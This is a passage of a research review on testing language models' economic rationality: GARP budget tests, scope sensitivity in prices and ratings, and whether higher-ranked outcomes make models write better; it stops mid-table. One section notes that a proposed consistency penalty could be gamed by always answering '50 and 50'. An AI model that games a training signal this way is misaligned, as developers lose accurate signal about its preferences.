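Many papers would say that this model wastes 20% of its income. Echenique objects that the figure doesn't correspond to any particular saving. Buying both bundles at week 2's prices would have saved $20 of the $200, and buying each at the other week's prices would have saved $70. The index also doesn't measure how often a chooser is inconsistent. In another of Echenique's examples, a shopper who follows one taste in nine periods out of ten scores 0.8, as does one who switches between two tastes every period.

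### Where monotonicity comes in

The argument about the two weeks depends on monotonicity, the assumption that more is better. In week 1, the model could have bought 10 kg of meat and spent the remaining $50 on 5 kg of tomatoes. Under monotonicity, that bundle is better than the meat alone, and the model chose its mixture over it. Without an assumption like this, no set of purchases would be inconsistent, because a chooser who is indifferent between all bundles could buy anything.

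Passing the test is therefore little evidence that a model prefers more. A model that disliked tomatoes and always spent its whole budget on meat would score 1, and its choices would fit a utility function that gives tomatoes a tiny positive value as well as one that gives them a negative value.

Unspent money would be better evidence. A model that leaves part of its budget unspent could have bought more of both goods, though it may have another use for the money. But the formulas above treat the amount spent as the whole budget, so they ignore unspent money. The experiments on language models are also unlikely to record any. One tells the model that its 100 points "need to be" invested or spent, and another discards any answer that doesn't add up to 100.

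A second check works even when the model must spend its whole budget. Suppose it divides 100 points between two assets, each equally likely to be the only one that pays out. Asset A pays $1 per point and asset B pays $0.50. A model that puts 20 points in A and 80 in B will get $20 or $40. It could have had the same chances of $20 and $40 by putting 40 points in each, then used the remaining 20 points to add to its payouts. A model that chooses a larger payout from B than from A is therefore choosing less money, and *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) treats such choices as errors rather than as an attitude to risk.

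GARP doesn't detect when a model buys more of the costlier of two equally likely payoffs. A model that always put all its points in asset B would score a perfect 1, even when that meant taking a 50% chance of $50 over a 50% chance of $100. In the three human datasets that *Approximate Expected Utility Rationalization* (2021) examines, people bought more of the costlier payoff in 24% to 34% of choices on average, and those with an index of exactly 1 did so about as often. *Motives for Delegating Financial Decisions* (2023) describes an experiment that checks separately for unspent money and for buying too much of the costlier payoff, by including one option of each kind in every budget. The same design would suit language models.

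### GPT-3.5 and the wording of prices

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, gave the test to GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model then behind ChatGPT. It divided 100 points between two goods in 25 rounds with random prices, and the researchers ran each of four tasks 100 times. They also gave the tasks to 347 people. In one variation, they wrote prices as points per unit ("1.25 points buy 1 kg") instead of units per point ("1 point buys 0.8 kg"). In another, they listed 11 bundles to choose from. The average index was as follows:

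| Goods | People | GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5, prices reworded | GPT-3.5, 11 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two risky assets | 0.980 | 0.998 | 0.901 | 0.843 |
| Money today and in a month | 0.985 | 0.997 | 0.884 | 0.908 |
| Money for oneself and for another | 0.967 | 0.997 | 0.698 | 0.871 |
| Meat and tomatoes | 0.963 | 0.999 | 0.894 | 0.780 |

With the original wording, between 81 and 95 of the 100 runs contained no violations, depending on the task. Neither raising the temperature from 0 to 1 nor telling the model to answer as a woman, a child or a college graduate made a significant difference. But with reworded prices, GPT-3.5 did no better than chance at dividing money between itself and another person, since simulated random choosers averaged about 0.72.

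Splitting points in proportion to the two numbers in the question could explain much of this. If a point buys 0.8 kg of meat or 0.2 kg of tomatoes, a model following this rule spends 80 points on meat and 20 on tomatoes. The rule always scores 1, because a shopper with the utility function √*a* + √*b*, where *a* and *b* are the amounts of the two goods, would make the same choices. The preferences that Chen and colleagues fitted to GPT-3.5's food choices imply a split of about 79 to 21 in this example.

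With the reworded prices, the numbers in the question are 1.25 and 5. A model with the same habit would put 20 points on meat and 80 on tomatoes, and buy 16 kg of each. Apart from errors, it would buy equal amounts at any prices, so relative amounts would no longer depend on relative prices. In the asset task, the correlation between the two did shrink from −0.984 to −0.053.

Chen and colleagues suggest instead that the model fell back on even splits. Occasional even splits may have contributed, but a model that always answered "50 and 50" would have scored a perfect 1 whatever the prices, with a correlation of −1. Whatever the cause, a near-perfect index under one wording doesn't show that the model's preferences between the goods are stable.

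### Four later models

In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) repeated the asset task and the task of sharing money with another person, using GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and two small open-weight models. In their standard version, each round was a separate question in one long conversation. They also tried putting all 25 rounds in one prompt, and offering 21 fixed splits instead of a free choice.

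GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 averaged at least 0.994 in every version. The small models' averages fell when the format changed:

| Model and task | Separate questions | One prompt | 21 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, assets | 0.953 | 0.841 | 0.853 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, sharing | 0.968 | 0.756 | 0.936 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, assets | 0.980 | 0.739 | 0.902 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, sharing | 0.994 | 0.889 | 0.916 |

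A fixed list of options did not cause the larger models the problems it had caused GPT-3.5. But Wang and colleagues always stated prices the same way, so their results don't show whether GPT-4o could also have handled prices in points per unit.

The evidence conflicts on whether assigning a model a role changes its consistency. Wang and colleagues assigned the models ages, genders, ethnicities, levels of education and occupations, and none of these significantly changed the index. But *Revealed Rationality* cites a 2025 study by Wen in which roles such as "biotechnology expert" and "economist" made violations of GARP much more common. One precaution is to keep the role fixed within each set of rounds. If a model answers some rounds as a nurse and others as an investor, its pooled answers may violate GARP even if it is consistent in each role.

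### How easily random choices pass

A test with few budgets is easy to pass by luck. In the meat and tomatoes example, the two budget lines cross at 6⅔ kg of each good. The choices contradict each other only if the model buys less than 6⅔ kg of meat in week 1 and less than 6⅔ kg of tomatoes in week 2. If the model picked a random point on each line, each condition would have a 1/3 chance of holding and both together a 1/9 chance, so it would pass 89% of the time.

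With 25 budgets, luck is no longer a good explanation. In Chen and colleagues' simulation, 99.9% of random choosers violated GARP.

Adding goods has the opposite effect, making the test easier to pass by chance. *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions* (Crawford and Tian, 2026) gives an example in which 82% of possible choices from two budgets satisfy GARP with two goods, and about 95% do with three. In simulations based on price variation in grocery data, more than 90% of random choosers passed a test with ten budgets and nine goods. With 20 budgets, it took 13 goods to reach that pass rate. A realistic shopping list can therefore be a much easier test for a language model than a choice between a few goods.

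A model can also beat random choice by following a simple rule. One that always splits its points evenly, or always buys asset B, passes with any number of budgets. *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis* (Gauthier, Malhotra and Troccoli Moretti, 2022) calculates how many budgets are needed to detect a departure of a given size from rational choice, without assuming that the alternative is random. The result requires that a small change in price never greatly changes what the chooser buys. It is doubtful that language models meet this condition, since some have misjudged whether 9.11 or 9.9 is larger.

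### Allowing for random error

Small mistakes can violate GARP even if the underlying preference is consistent. Suppose a model means to split $100 evenly between meat and tomatoes. In the first round both cost $10 per kg, and the model spends $45 on meat by mistake. In the second, meat costs $11 and tomatoes $9, and it spends $56 on meat. The first bundle would have cost $99 in the second round, and the second bundle about $99.80 in the first. Each time, the model could have bought the other bundle and had money left over, so its choices contradict each other, although the index is still 0.998.

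The share of runs without a violation is therefore very sensitive to noise, while the index is much less so. In the sharing task, 19 of GPT-3.5's 100 runs violated GARP, but the average index of 0.997 across all runs implies that those 19 averaged about 0.98. Slips of this kind might explain these violations.

Some researchers set a cutoff. Chen and colleagues, for example, fitted preferences only to choosers with an index of at least 0.95. But the same cutoff can be lenient with one set of budgets and strict with another. Allowing a few errors also makes a test easier to pass by chance. For one test with few budgets, *Revealing Choice Bracketing* (2020) calculates that random choices pass 9% of the time if no errors are allowed, 26% with one and 41% with two.

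Measuring the noise would be better. A researcher can repeat some budgets, with the goods in both orders, to see how much the answers vary. The researcher can then fit a utility function, simulate many runs of a chooser who follows it with that much error, and check whether the language model's index is lower than nearly all the simulated ones. A low index would then be evidence against a stable preference with noise, at least of the kind simulated. Comparing the index with random choice is a weaker test, since it shows only whether the model is more consistent than a chooser with no preferences. *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (2024) notes that Cherchye and colleagues have used the index in a formal statistical test.

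### Turning the axiom into a training signal

Because these tests need no correct answers, they could also help train models. In *Revealed Rationality*, the economist Isaiah Andrews proposes generating budget problems automatically, collecting a model's answers and using 1 minus the index as a penalty. The shopper in the first example would get a penalty of 0.2. Andrews suggests similar penalties for inconsistent probabilities and for choices under uncertainty that no single set of beliefs and values can explain.

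Afriat's theorem is appealing because it works in both directions. A model's answers satisfy GARP exactly when some utility function explains them, so if they pass, no further test of the same answers can rule out such a function. Andrews also recommends describing each problem in several ways, so that contradictions between paraphrases count toward the penalty. This would address the weakness that rewording the prices exposed in GPT-3.5.

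The index can equal 1 even though the choices violate GARP, if another bundle costs exactly as much as the one the model bought. Andrews proves that drawing prices at random from a continuous range rules this out with probability one. The proof requires that the model spend its whole budget, which again assumes part of monotonicity, and that each choice depend only on that round's prices and budget. The second condition may fail in a long conversation like the one Wang and colleagues used, where the model can see its earlier answers.

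Andrews presents the method without experiments. The closest result he cites is by Aguiar and Kashaev, who trained a forecasting model on artificial data that satisfy GARP and found that it predicted consumers' choices much better. This is evidence that the axiom helps predict what consumers choose, but the forecasting model wasn't making choices of its own.

Andrews stresses that a perfectly consistent model may still have terrible values, so developers would need other training signals too. The penalty might teach a model to ignore prices, since answering "50 and 50" every time reduces the penalty to zero. It also would not correct a model that always bought asset B, even when asset A paid twice as much. To correct that, developers would have to directly penalize choosing less money.

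## Asking for prices and ratings

In a budget test, the researcher sets the prices. The researcher can instead ask the model to name a price or rate an outcome on a scale. Unlike a choice between two letters, numerical answers indicate how much better one amount is than another. But a model asked only about $800,000 isn't comparing it with $600,000, so it may give the two sums almost the same rating even if it would always choose the larger one.

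### Scope sensitivity

Economists ask people for prices when a good has no market. In a contingent valuation survey, they describe a public good, such as cleaner lakes, and ask respondents what they would pay for it. If *W*(*q*) is the stated price for quantity *q*, scope sensitivity requires

$$W(q_2) > W(q_1) \quad \text{whenever} \quad q_2 > q_1$$

This is the strict form of monotonicity, applied to prices. Someone who names the same price for both quantities is insensitive to scope but has not ranked more below less. The condition requires the price to rise, but not by any particular amount, so ten times as many birds need not be worth ten times the price. Carson (1997), in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*, notes that attempts to derive the right increase have needed strong extra assumptions.

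The debate began in 1984, when the psychologist Daniel Kahneman argued that people would pay only slightly more to clean up all the lakes in Ontario than the lakes in one small part of it. Carson later read the values off Kahneman's graph and found that people would pay about 50% more for the whole province.

The best-known evidence comes from *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues, 1992), a study Exxon commissioned after the Exxon Valdez oil spill. The researchers recruited 1,205 people in two shopping malls in Georgia and asked what they would pay for wire-net covers to protect migratory waterfowl. Each person was given only one number of birds. According to Carson, people said they would pay an average of $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000, and the median was $25 for all three numbers.

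The drop from $80 to $78 is too small to show that people prefer to save fewer birds. A mean can differ from the median by at most one standard deviation, so the standard deviation of the answers must have been at least about $53. With roughly 285 usable answers per group, the difference between two averages would have a standard error of at least $4.

The near-identical prices are harder to dismiss, though the wording of the questionnaires may have contributed to them. The questionnaires also described the three numbers as "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%" of the bird population, so anyone thinking in percentages would have seen little difference. Carson, who had also run such surveys, still counts the study as evidence of insensitivity, but he argues that it is not typical of the method and points to more than 30 other tests on separate groups.

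A smaller repeat of the bird survey shows that a few answers can put averages in the wrong order. The researchers David Schkade and John Payne had 87 people think aloud while answering, and the averages were $84, $62 and $122. When Carson left out the two highest answers, $1,000 and $1,200, the averages became $54, $62 and $88, which is the expected order.

People can also have good reasons to name a lower price for more of a good. Carson points out that respondents may doubt that a very large program would work. Someone who thinks a small program will certainly work and a large one probably won't can pay more for the small one and still want more of the good.

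### Rating amounts alone and side by side

Kahneman thought earlier researchers had missed the problem because they asked the same people about several quantities. Someone who has just offered $80 for 2,000 birds will probably notice that 20,000 should be worth more. Psychologists distinguish separate evaluation, in which a person judges one option alone, from joint evaluation, in which the person can compare several.

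An informal early test, *Does Chat-GPT display 'Scope Insensitivity'?*, found a similar difference in GPT-3.5. The test asked the model what share of revenue a company should spend on a problem that took a day of work per week from each affected employee. In separate chats, the model gave the same answer whenever the problem affected more than 25% of employees. When the questions were all in one chat, its answers rose with the number affected. But the problems in that chat were ordered from smallest to largest, so the model may have just continued a rising series.

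Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, ran a much more thorough test on ten models. They asked how happy or unhappy the model would feel about winning or losing a sum between £0.20 and £12, on a scale from −50 to +50. (They don't take the answers as evidence that models feel anything.) For gains, they fitted the curve

$$v(x) = \beta x^{\rho}$$

where β is the rating for £1 and ρ measures how strongly the rating responds to the amount. An exponent of 1 gives a straight line, and an exponent of 0 gives every sum the same rating.

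Nine models with chat or instruction training rated each sum in a separate prompt, and their exponents for gains and losses ranged from 0.01 to 0.37. A tenth model, without that training, had an exponent of about 0.07 in an earlier run. A model with an exponent of 0.01 rates winning £12 only 4% higher than winning £0.20, although £12 is 60 times as much.

Marks and Vollberg then gave two of the models, GPT-5 nano and Kimi K2.5, more to compare:

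| Condition | Exponents, money | Exponents, stock prices |
|---|---|---|
| Each outcome in a separate prompt | 0.16–0.20 | 0.26–0.43 |
| One at a time, with earlier ratings visible | 0.34–0.56 | 0.52–0.68 |
| All outcomes in one prompt | 0.87–0.98 | 0.98–0.99 |

Showing the earlier ratings made the curves straighter, but they became nearly linear only when the model rated everything together. Rating everything together also changes the format from single answers to a list, which might itself lead a model to use the whole scale. Showing the earlier ratings keeps the single answers, so it is better evidence that comparison matters. Two models are too few to establish how general the effect is.

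### Why flat ratings produce reversals

A curve with diminishing returns is consistent with monotonicity even if it is very flat, but small errors can then easily swap the order of nearby amounts. The table shows how easily this happens for £9 and £12, which are in the same ratio as $600,000 and $800,000. It uses the fitted curves for Kimi K2.5 and, for comparison, an invented curve that is almost flat. The calculation assumes that each rating has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 5 points, and does not account for the limits of the scale.

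| Curve | Rating for £9 | Rating for £12 | Chance that £9 gets the higher rating | Ratings of each sum needed to cut this to 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5, all together | 37.9 | 50.0 | 4% | 1 |
| Kimi K2.5, separately | 28.6 | 30.2 | 41% | About 47 |
| Almost flat (exponent 0.03) | 40.0 | 40.3 | 48% | About 1,100 |

Averaging more ratings reduces random error but not errors tied to particular numbers. If a model tends to rate round sums two points higher, it could rate £10 above £12 when asked about each separately, however often the researcher repeats the questions. The reversal might disappear if the researcher used £10.30 and £12.40 instead.

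The limits of the scale add to the problem, because a model that has already given £6 the highest possible rating can't show a preference for £12 over £6. Gemini 3 Flash gave gains of £0.20 to £2 an average rating of about 38, and gains of £6 to £12 an average of almost 50.

Even so, Marks and Vollberg found no sign of a general preference for less. They checked all 570 simulated participants in their main experiments for faults, including ratings that fell strongly as the amounts rose, and found no reason to exclude any.

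The models' choices also followed the amounts much more closely than their separate ratings did. Suppose Kimi K2.5 is offered either £4 for certain or a 50% chance of £12. With an exponent of 0.2, the certain £4 has a much higher expected rating, but the gamble is worth more on average, at £6. Kimi and four other models took the gamble in at least 94% of trials in which it had the higher average payoff. Marks and Vollberg caution that this doesn't prove that ratings and choices come from different values, because a choice always involves a comparison. Still, separate ratings are a poor substitute for asking a model to choose if a researcher wants to know which sum it prefers.

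### Donations that fall as victims increase

Some numerical answers go down when the number of people in need goes up. *Narrative over Numbers* (Raiyan, 2026) tested 16 models for the identifiable victim effect, the tendency to give more to one person with a name and a story than to a large group described by statistics. The models chose how many whole dollars of a $5 budget to donate.

In one experiment, increasing the number of victims from one to 3 million lowered the average donation from $3.29 to $2.38, or about 28%. Raiyan compares this to psychophysical numbing, in which each additional victim matters less than the one before. But numbing of that kind would make donations level off rather than fall. The effect also varied widely by model, from a steep fall in Llama 3 70B's donations to no change in those from Granite 3.3 8B and Qwen3 235B.

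The fall is too large to be sampling noise, but it isn't clear that the models valued 3 million lives less than one. The bird survey varied how many birds the payment would save, while Raiyan varied how many people needed help and kept the budget at $5. That might feed one child for a few days, but it provides only a fraction of a cent for each of 3 million people. A model could want to help as many people as possible and still think $5 would achieve less in the larger crisis. A test of monotonicity would have to state how many people each donation saves.

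Another experiment compared donations to one victim with donations to a group of eight. When the prompt gave full personal details, the average donations were almost identical, at $3.598 and $3.594. Without identifying details, the single victim received $3.33 and the group $3.13. The limited budget may also explain some of this, but it can't fully explain the near-identical donations, because they were well below the $5 limit.

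The models gave more to one named girl, Rokia, than to a larger group of victims described by statistics, even when they considered both together. When they saw the two causes separately, they gave an average of $2.94 to Rokia and $2.78 to the group. When they had to divide one budget, they gave Rokia $2.47 and the group $1.28, and kept the rest. Raiyan concludes from a different comparison of averages that joint evaluation weakens the effect, but the gap was much wider when the models divided one budget ($1.19) than when they saw the causes separately ($0.16).

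Joint evaluation probably helped with sums of money because the sums differed only in size. Rokia and the larger group also differ in how much the prompt says about them, and a model can't work out from comparing them how much weight to give a personal story. Models varied in the weight they gave it. In Raiyan's basic experiment, Kimi K2.5 gave $4.36 to identified victims and $3.18 to statistical ones, while GPT-5.2 gave $3.27 and $3.95.

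### Two ways to ask for a price

If a model has a stable value for a hotel room, different questions about its price should lead to the same value. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* with two kinds of question. Each prompt briefly described a user, such as someone who mainly wants a low fare, so the answers are the model's estimates of what that user would pay. In the first kind, the model gave the highest price the user would pay for an item. In the second, it was given two items with listed prices and estimated how much the second price would have to change to make the user indifferent between them.

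Ford and colleagues assumed that an offer *a*, consisting of item *x* at price *p*, is worth the value of the item minus its price:

$$U(a)=U(x)-p$$

Suppose a model says that the user would pay up to $150 for a room in a mid-range hotel and $300 for one in a luxury hotel. If the rooms cost $100 and $550, the mid-range offer is worth a net $50 to the user and the luxury offer −$250, so the luxury room would have to be $300 cheaper to match. If the model says $150 when asked directly how much cheaper it would have to be, its answers differ by $150. By both answers, the mid-range offer is better at these prices and the luxury room is worth more than the mid-range room, so such a disagreement need not violate monotonicity.

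The experiment covered flights, apartments and hotels, with three user descriptions for each. Each of six models answered 300 questions 15 times. Ford and colleagues describe answer *i* to question *c* as the sum of three parts:

$$Y_c^i = m_c(U^*) + \delta_c + \varepsilon_c^i$$

The first part, *m*_c(*U*\*), is the answer implied by the single set of values that best fits all the questions in a group. The second, δ_c, is a lasting difference between that answer and the model's average answer. The third, ε, is random error that differs each time, and it is the only part that shrinks when more answers are averaged.

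To measure how badly the best set of values fits, Ford and colleagues calculated *T*, the root mean squared gap between the observed averages and the fitted answers. If all *Q* questions have the same variance σ², and the fit estimates *r* values, then

$$E[T^2] = \frac{Q-r}{Q}\frac{\sigma^2}{n}+\frac{1}{Q}\sum_c\delta_c^2$$

Each hotel group had 23 questions about three rooms. If individual answers varied with a standard deviation of $100 and the lasting discrepancies were typically $100, *T* would be about $103 with 15 answers per question and still about $100 with 1,500. Without lasting discrepancies, the same increase in answers would reduce *T* from $24 to $2.40.

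A bootstrap test estimates how large *T* would be from random error alone:

1. Fit the best set of values to the average answers and record *T*.
2. For each question, subtract the average from the individual answers to isolate their random variation.
3. Add randomly drawn errors from that question to the answer implied by the fitted values. This creates artificial data with noise but no lasting discrepancies.
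4. Refit the values to the artificial data, record the new *T*, and repeat 2,000 times.

If the real *T* is larger than nearly all the simulated ones, random error is an unlikely explanation. After a Bonferroni correction, five models failed the test in all nine groups, and Qwen 3.6 27B failed in four. The average values of *T* were as follows, with percentages of the listed prices in brackets:

| Model | Flights | Apartments, per month | Hotels, per night |
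|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $17 (4.6%) | $38 (1.6%) | $109 (19.9%) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | $8 (2.1%) | $48 (2.0%) | $104 (18.9%) |
| GPT-5.5 | $15 (4.0%) | $52 (2.2%) | $106 (19.2%) |
| GPT-OSS 120B | $11 (3.0%) | $74 (3.2%) | $128 (23.2%) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | $18 (4.9%) | $142 (6.1%) | $198 (36.0%) |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | $18 (5.0%) | $65 (2.8%) | $247 (44.9%) |

A larger gap is not always better evidence of a lasting discrepancy. For apartments, random error could explain Qwen's average gap of $65 in all three groups, but it could not explain Claude's average gap of $38 in any of them. The hotel results may look worse partly because the hotel questions were designed differently, with only three rooms, priced at $100, $550 and $1,000.

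Two local checks helped locate the disagreements. The first compared a direct answer about two offers with the sum of the answers obtained by going through an intermediate offer. These differed significantly in 6% to 69% of comparisons, depending on the model. The second compared the direct answer with the difference between two separately stated prices, as in the hotel room example. These differed in 42% to 88% of comparisons.

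In 19 of the 288 comparisons of the second kind, the two methods significantly favored opposite offers. Random error would produce at most about seven such cases. Only one of the 19 involved hotels, even though hotels had the largest gaps relative to price. The listed hotel prices were at least $450 apart, so an error of $100 would rarely change which offer looked better. Flights and apartments had smaller gaps, but their offers were probably closer in value.

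Scope insensitivity might explain some of the disagreement between direct answers and sums. If a model names almost the same amount for a small change as for a large one, the sum for 16 small changes will be far too high. Ford and colleagues split four large changes, such as a longer flight time, into 2 to 16 small steps. The average disagreement was larger with 16 steps than with 2 in every model, and in GPT-OSS 120B it rose from 8% of the listed price to 36%. Ford and colleagues don't report whether the sums were too high or too low in this test, so other explanations remain possible.

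They also used only one wording for each kind of question. A discrepancy that is lasting in their sense would remain however many times the question was repeated, but it might disappear if the question were reworded.

### Choosing the safer gamble and pricing the riskier one

The 2026 LessWrong experiment on gambles compared prices with choices rather than with other prices. It tested Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.5 on 28 pairs in which one gamble was safer and the other had a larger payoff, and on eight pairs in which one gamble was simply better.

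Let *c* be the share of choices that favor the safer gamble, and *d* the share of price comparisons that favor the riskier one, with ties split evenly. If choices and prices are independent, the chance that they disagree is

$$I = cd+(1-c)(1-d)$$

In the main format, this rate averaged 48.4% at the lowest reasoning settings and 30.7% at the highest. The first figure is not very informative by itself, because random choices and prices would disagree 50% of the time.

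The experiment therefore also reported the least disagreement that the two shares allow:

$$L = |c-(1-d)| = |c+d-1|$$

If a model chooses the safer gamble 80% of the time but prices it higher only 35% of the time, at least 45% of the paired answers must disagree, however the researcher pairs them. This lower bound averaged 34.2% at the lowest reasoning settings and 27.1% at the highest. With ten answers per question, a model that answered at random would average roughly 17%, because the formula counts random errors in either direction as disagreement.

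Comparing the two directions of disagreement avoids this problem. At the lowest settings, the models chose the safer gamble but priced the riskier one higher 38.9% of the time, and did the opposite 9.5% of the time. The difference of 29.4 percentage points is the average of *c* + *d* − 1, which is how much more often the models favored the safer gamble in choices than in prices. Random errors in opposite directions would largely cancel in this average. At the highest settings, the difference was still 20.1 points.

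This rules out sampling noise as the main explanation, but a stable preference combined with some kinds of noise could still explain the result. If a model chose the safer gamble 95% of the time and priced it higher 60% of the time, the lower bound would be 35%, yet the model would favor the same gamble under both methods. O'Donoghue and colleagues showed that symmetric noise can produce such a difference if prices are noisier than choices. Pairs in which one method gives a rate above 50% and the other a rate below it would be stronger evidence, but we can't tell from the published averages how many there were.

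One common explanation is that asking for a price draws attention to the payoffs, which are also in dollars, while asking for a choice draws attention to the chance of winning. The models may also have learned the pattern from descriptions of similar experiments on people. But the pattern is less uniform in people than is often thought. When O'Donoghue and colleagues linked individual choices to individual prices, choices showed more risk aversion than prices in only about half of the groups of data, and less in the other half.

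### Prices inferred from choices

Researchers can avoid asking for a price by calculating one from choices, but this can also make a model appear to prefer less money. Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, had models choose between hotel rooms that differed in price, view, floor and other features. They fitted a utility function with a coefficient for each feature. The implied price of a harbor view is

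$$\text{WTP}_{\text{view}}=-\frac{\beta_{\text{view}}}{\beta_{\text{price}}}$$

where β_view is the utility of having the view and β_price is the change in utility when the room costs one dollar more. The second coefficient should be negative, since paying more leaves the user with less money.

Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave usable estimates, though these were generally higher than those from a study of human hotel guests. Among four smaller models, some had a positive price coefficient, which taken literally means they preferred to pay more.

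These models also tended to choose the first room whatever its features, and the fitted function explained little of their behavior. If a model ignores price, the true coefficient is zero, and the estimate will be positive about half the time by chance. When it is positive, the implied price of the view also has the wrong sign, and it can be enormous if the estimated price coefficient is close to zero. Reusens and colleagues left the smaller models out of their main results. A researcher could test whether any of them really preferred higher prices by offering two identical rooms at different prices, in both orders.

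## Whether larger stakes change behaviour

A model may rank saving 1,000 lives above saving one whenever researchers ask for a choice, a price or a rating, yet act the same way whichever number it can help to save. If the ranking guides the model's behaviour, a larger promised benefit should lead to at least as much effort as a smaller one.

This prediction needs only a few assumptions. Suppose effort *e* gives the model a chance *p*(*e*) of earning a reward worth *v*, at a cost of *c*(*e*), and the model chooses the effort that maximizes *p*(*e*)*v* − *c*(*e*). If it chooses *e*₁ for a reward worth *v*₁ and *e*₂ for a reward worth *v*₂, then

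$$p(e_1)v_1-c(e_1) \geq p(e_2)v_1-c(e_2), \qquad p(e_2)v_2-c(e_2) \geq p(e_1)v_2-c(e_1)$$

Adding the two inequalities cancels the costs:

$$[p(e_2)-p(e_1)](v_2-v_1) \geq 0$$

If the model's preferences are monotonic and *v*₂ is larger than *v*₁, its chance of earning the second reward can't be lower than its chance of earning the first. The chances can be equal, for example if effort has no downside for the model and it always does its best. Worse work for the larger reward would therefore violate monotonicity, but equal work would not.

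### A writing competition with lives at stake

Zhou and Ackerman tested whether models write better when a text could win funding for an outcome they rank highly. They took the outcomes from the fitted utilities of seven models, which had ranked numbers of lives almost perfectly in order of size. There were four lists of outcomes. One went up to 1,000 members of a religion, another to 60 people from one country, and a third to 60 animals of one species. The fourth contained political policies.

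The models wrote essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical incidents, and translated text from Chinese. They did every task twice, with prompts that differed only in what the competition's sponsor would fund. One outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking and the other from the bottom third. In one example from *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, the researchers' LessWrong post, the model argues for replacing street parking with bike lanes, and winning would fund a project to save 60 giant pandas.

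Three other models then judged each pair of texts blind, in both orders, and could declare a tie. Zhou and Ackerman used the same procedure to test other changes to the prompt:

| Text whose wins they counted | Text it competed against | Win rate, without ties | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome | Low-ranked outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| High-ranked outcome | Care at a children's hospital | 48.6% | 45.7–51.4% |
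| Instruction to make the greatest possible effort | No such instruction | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| Model told it is "world-class" | Model told it is "skilled" | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

Offering the models an outcome they ranked highly made no detectable difference to the texts they wrote. It significantly improved the texts in none of the 28 combinations of model and task, whereas the instruction to try hard did so in 25.

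The count of zero is weaker evidence than it looks. Only 3,865 of the 8,400 pairs had a winner, or about 138 per combination, so a win rate had to reach about 64% to be significant after correction for multiple tests. The overall interval is more informative, because even its upper limit of 53.6% corresponds to an effect about an eighth the size of the instruction's, measured in log-odds.

Larger differences in utility didn't reliably make the high-ranked side more likely to win either. For each additional unit of utility between the two outcomes, its odds of winning rose by a factor of 1.03, with an interval from 0.93 to 1.14. The win rate reached 57.3% in the tenth of pairs with the largest differences, but according to the LessWrong account, this result came entirely from the policies, and the models seemed to write worse for policies they disliked rather than better for those they liked.

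The two outcomes in the main comparison could differ in both kind and number, so it doesn't isolate the effect of quantity. On the religion list, every model's three highest outcomes saved 1,000 people and its three lowest saved one, so those pairs mostly compare numbers. But on the animal list, Qwen3.6 Plus ranked saving 60 cockroaches among its three lowest outcomes, which reflects the kind of animal more than the number saved.

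A cleaner test would keep the same kind of beneficiary and change only the number the prize would save. *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts* (2024) uses a similar design with money, with tips of $1, $10, $100 and $1,000 for a perfect response. Combining a range of rewards like this with blind judging would show whether the quality of the work ever falls as the reward grows.

### Whether the models could have written better

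A commenter on LessWrong raised the possibility that the models might already have been writing as well as they could, in which case no reward would have improved their texts. The researchers answered that the instruction to try hard had produced better texts than the ordinary prompt, whereas the high-ranked outcomes had not.

This is good evidence that the tasks left room for improvement. Some of the measured improvement may only reflect the judges' tendency to favor longer texts, since the instruction made essays about 17 words longer and incident reports about 66 words longer. But after adjusting for length, the essays still had deeper arguments and the translations were still more fluent.

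A model might not try harder for a reward even if it could do better. Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, suggest that training models to be helpful may push them to perform well whoever benefits. Such a model might work equally hard on every prompt unless the user asks for more. A lack of improvement in the experiment would then reflect its helpfulness training as much as weak preferences.

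Zhou and Ackerman chose writing tasks because a strongly worded appeal for effort did not improve scores on standard tests of science, mathematics and programming. They also tried the rewards on the programming test LiveCodeBench, where models solved 57.7% of problems when the reward was a high-ranked outcome, 59.5% when it was a low-ranked one and 57.3% without a reward. Since the appeal had not helped on that test, these similar scores add little to the writing results.

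The judges may also have missed small improvements, since 54% of the pairs ended in ties. So the researchers also measured 59 features of the texts, such as length and variety of vocabulary. With the instruction to try hard, 88.1% of the features moved in the direction the judges preferred, compared with 52.5% with high-ranked outcomes, which is about what chance would produce.

The only hint of an effect was in grant abstracts. Those for high-ranked outcomes were about 4.7 words longer (interval 1.8 to 7.5) and won 53.8% of the comparisons that had a winner. Neither result is strong enough to count as a finding, because the difference in length was not significant after correction for multiple tests and the interval for the win rate includes 50%. The measure is precise enough to rule out an effect as large as the instruction's, but not one this small.

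### Advice, refusals and test scores

In a study from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, Slama and colleagues also looked for effects beyond the quality of a text. They had five leading models, identified only as A to E, rank 72 possible donation recipients. The models chose between pairs of recipients and separately ranked 36 of them in a list. The two rankings agreed closely, with correlations of 0.91 or 0.92.

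A simulated user then told the model they had won $1,000 in a lottery and asked which of two entities should get the money. In another test, the user promised to donate a $1,000 competition prize to a named entity if the model correctly answered a true-or-false question about a short passage. The questions came from BoolQ, a standard reading test.

The table gives the correlation between each model's ranking and three kinds of behavior. A positive figure means the model recommended higher-ranked entities more, refused less often to advise on them, or answered more questions correctly for them.

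| Model | Donation advice | Willingness to advise | BoolQ accuracy |
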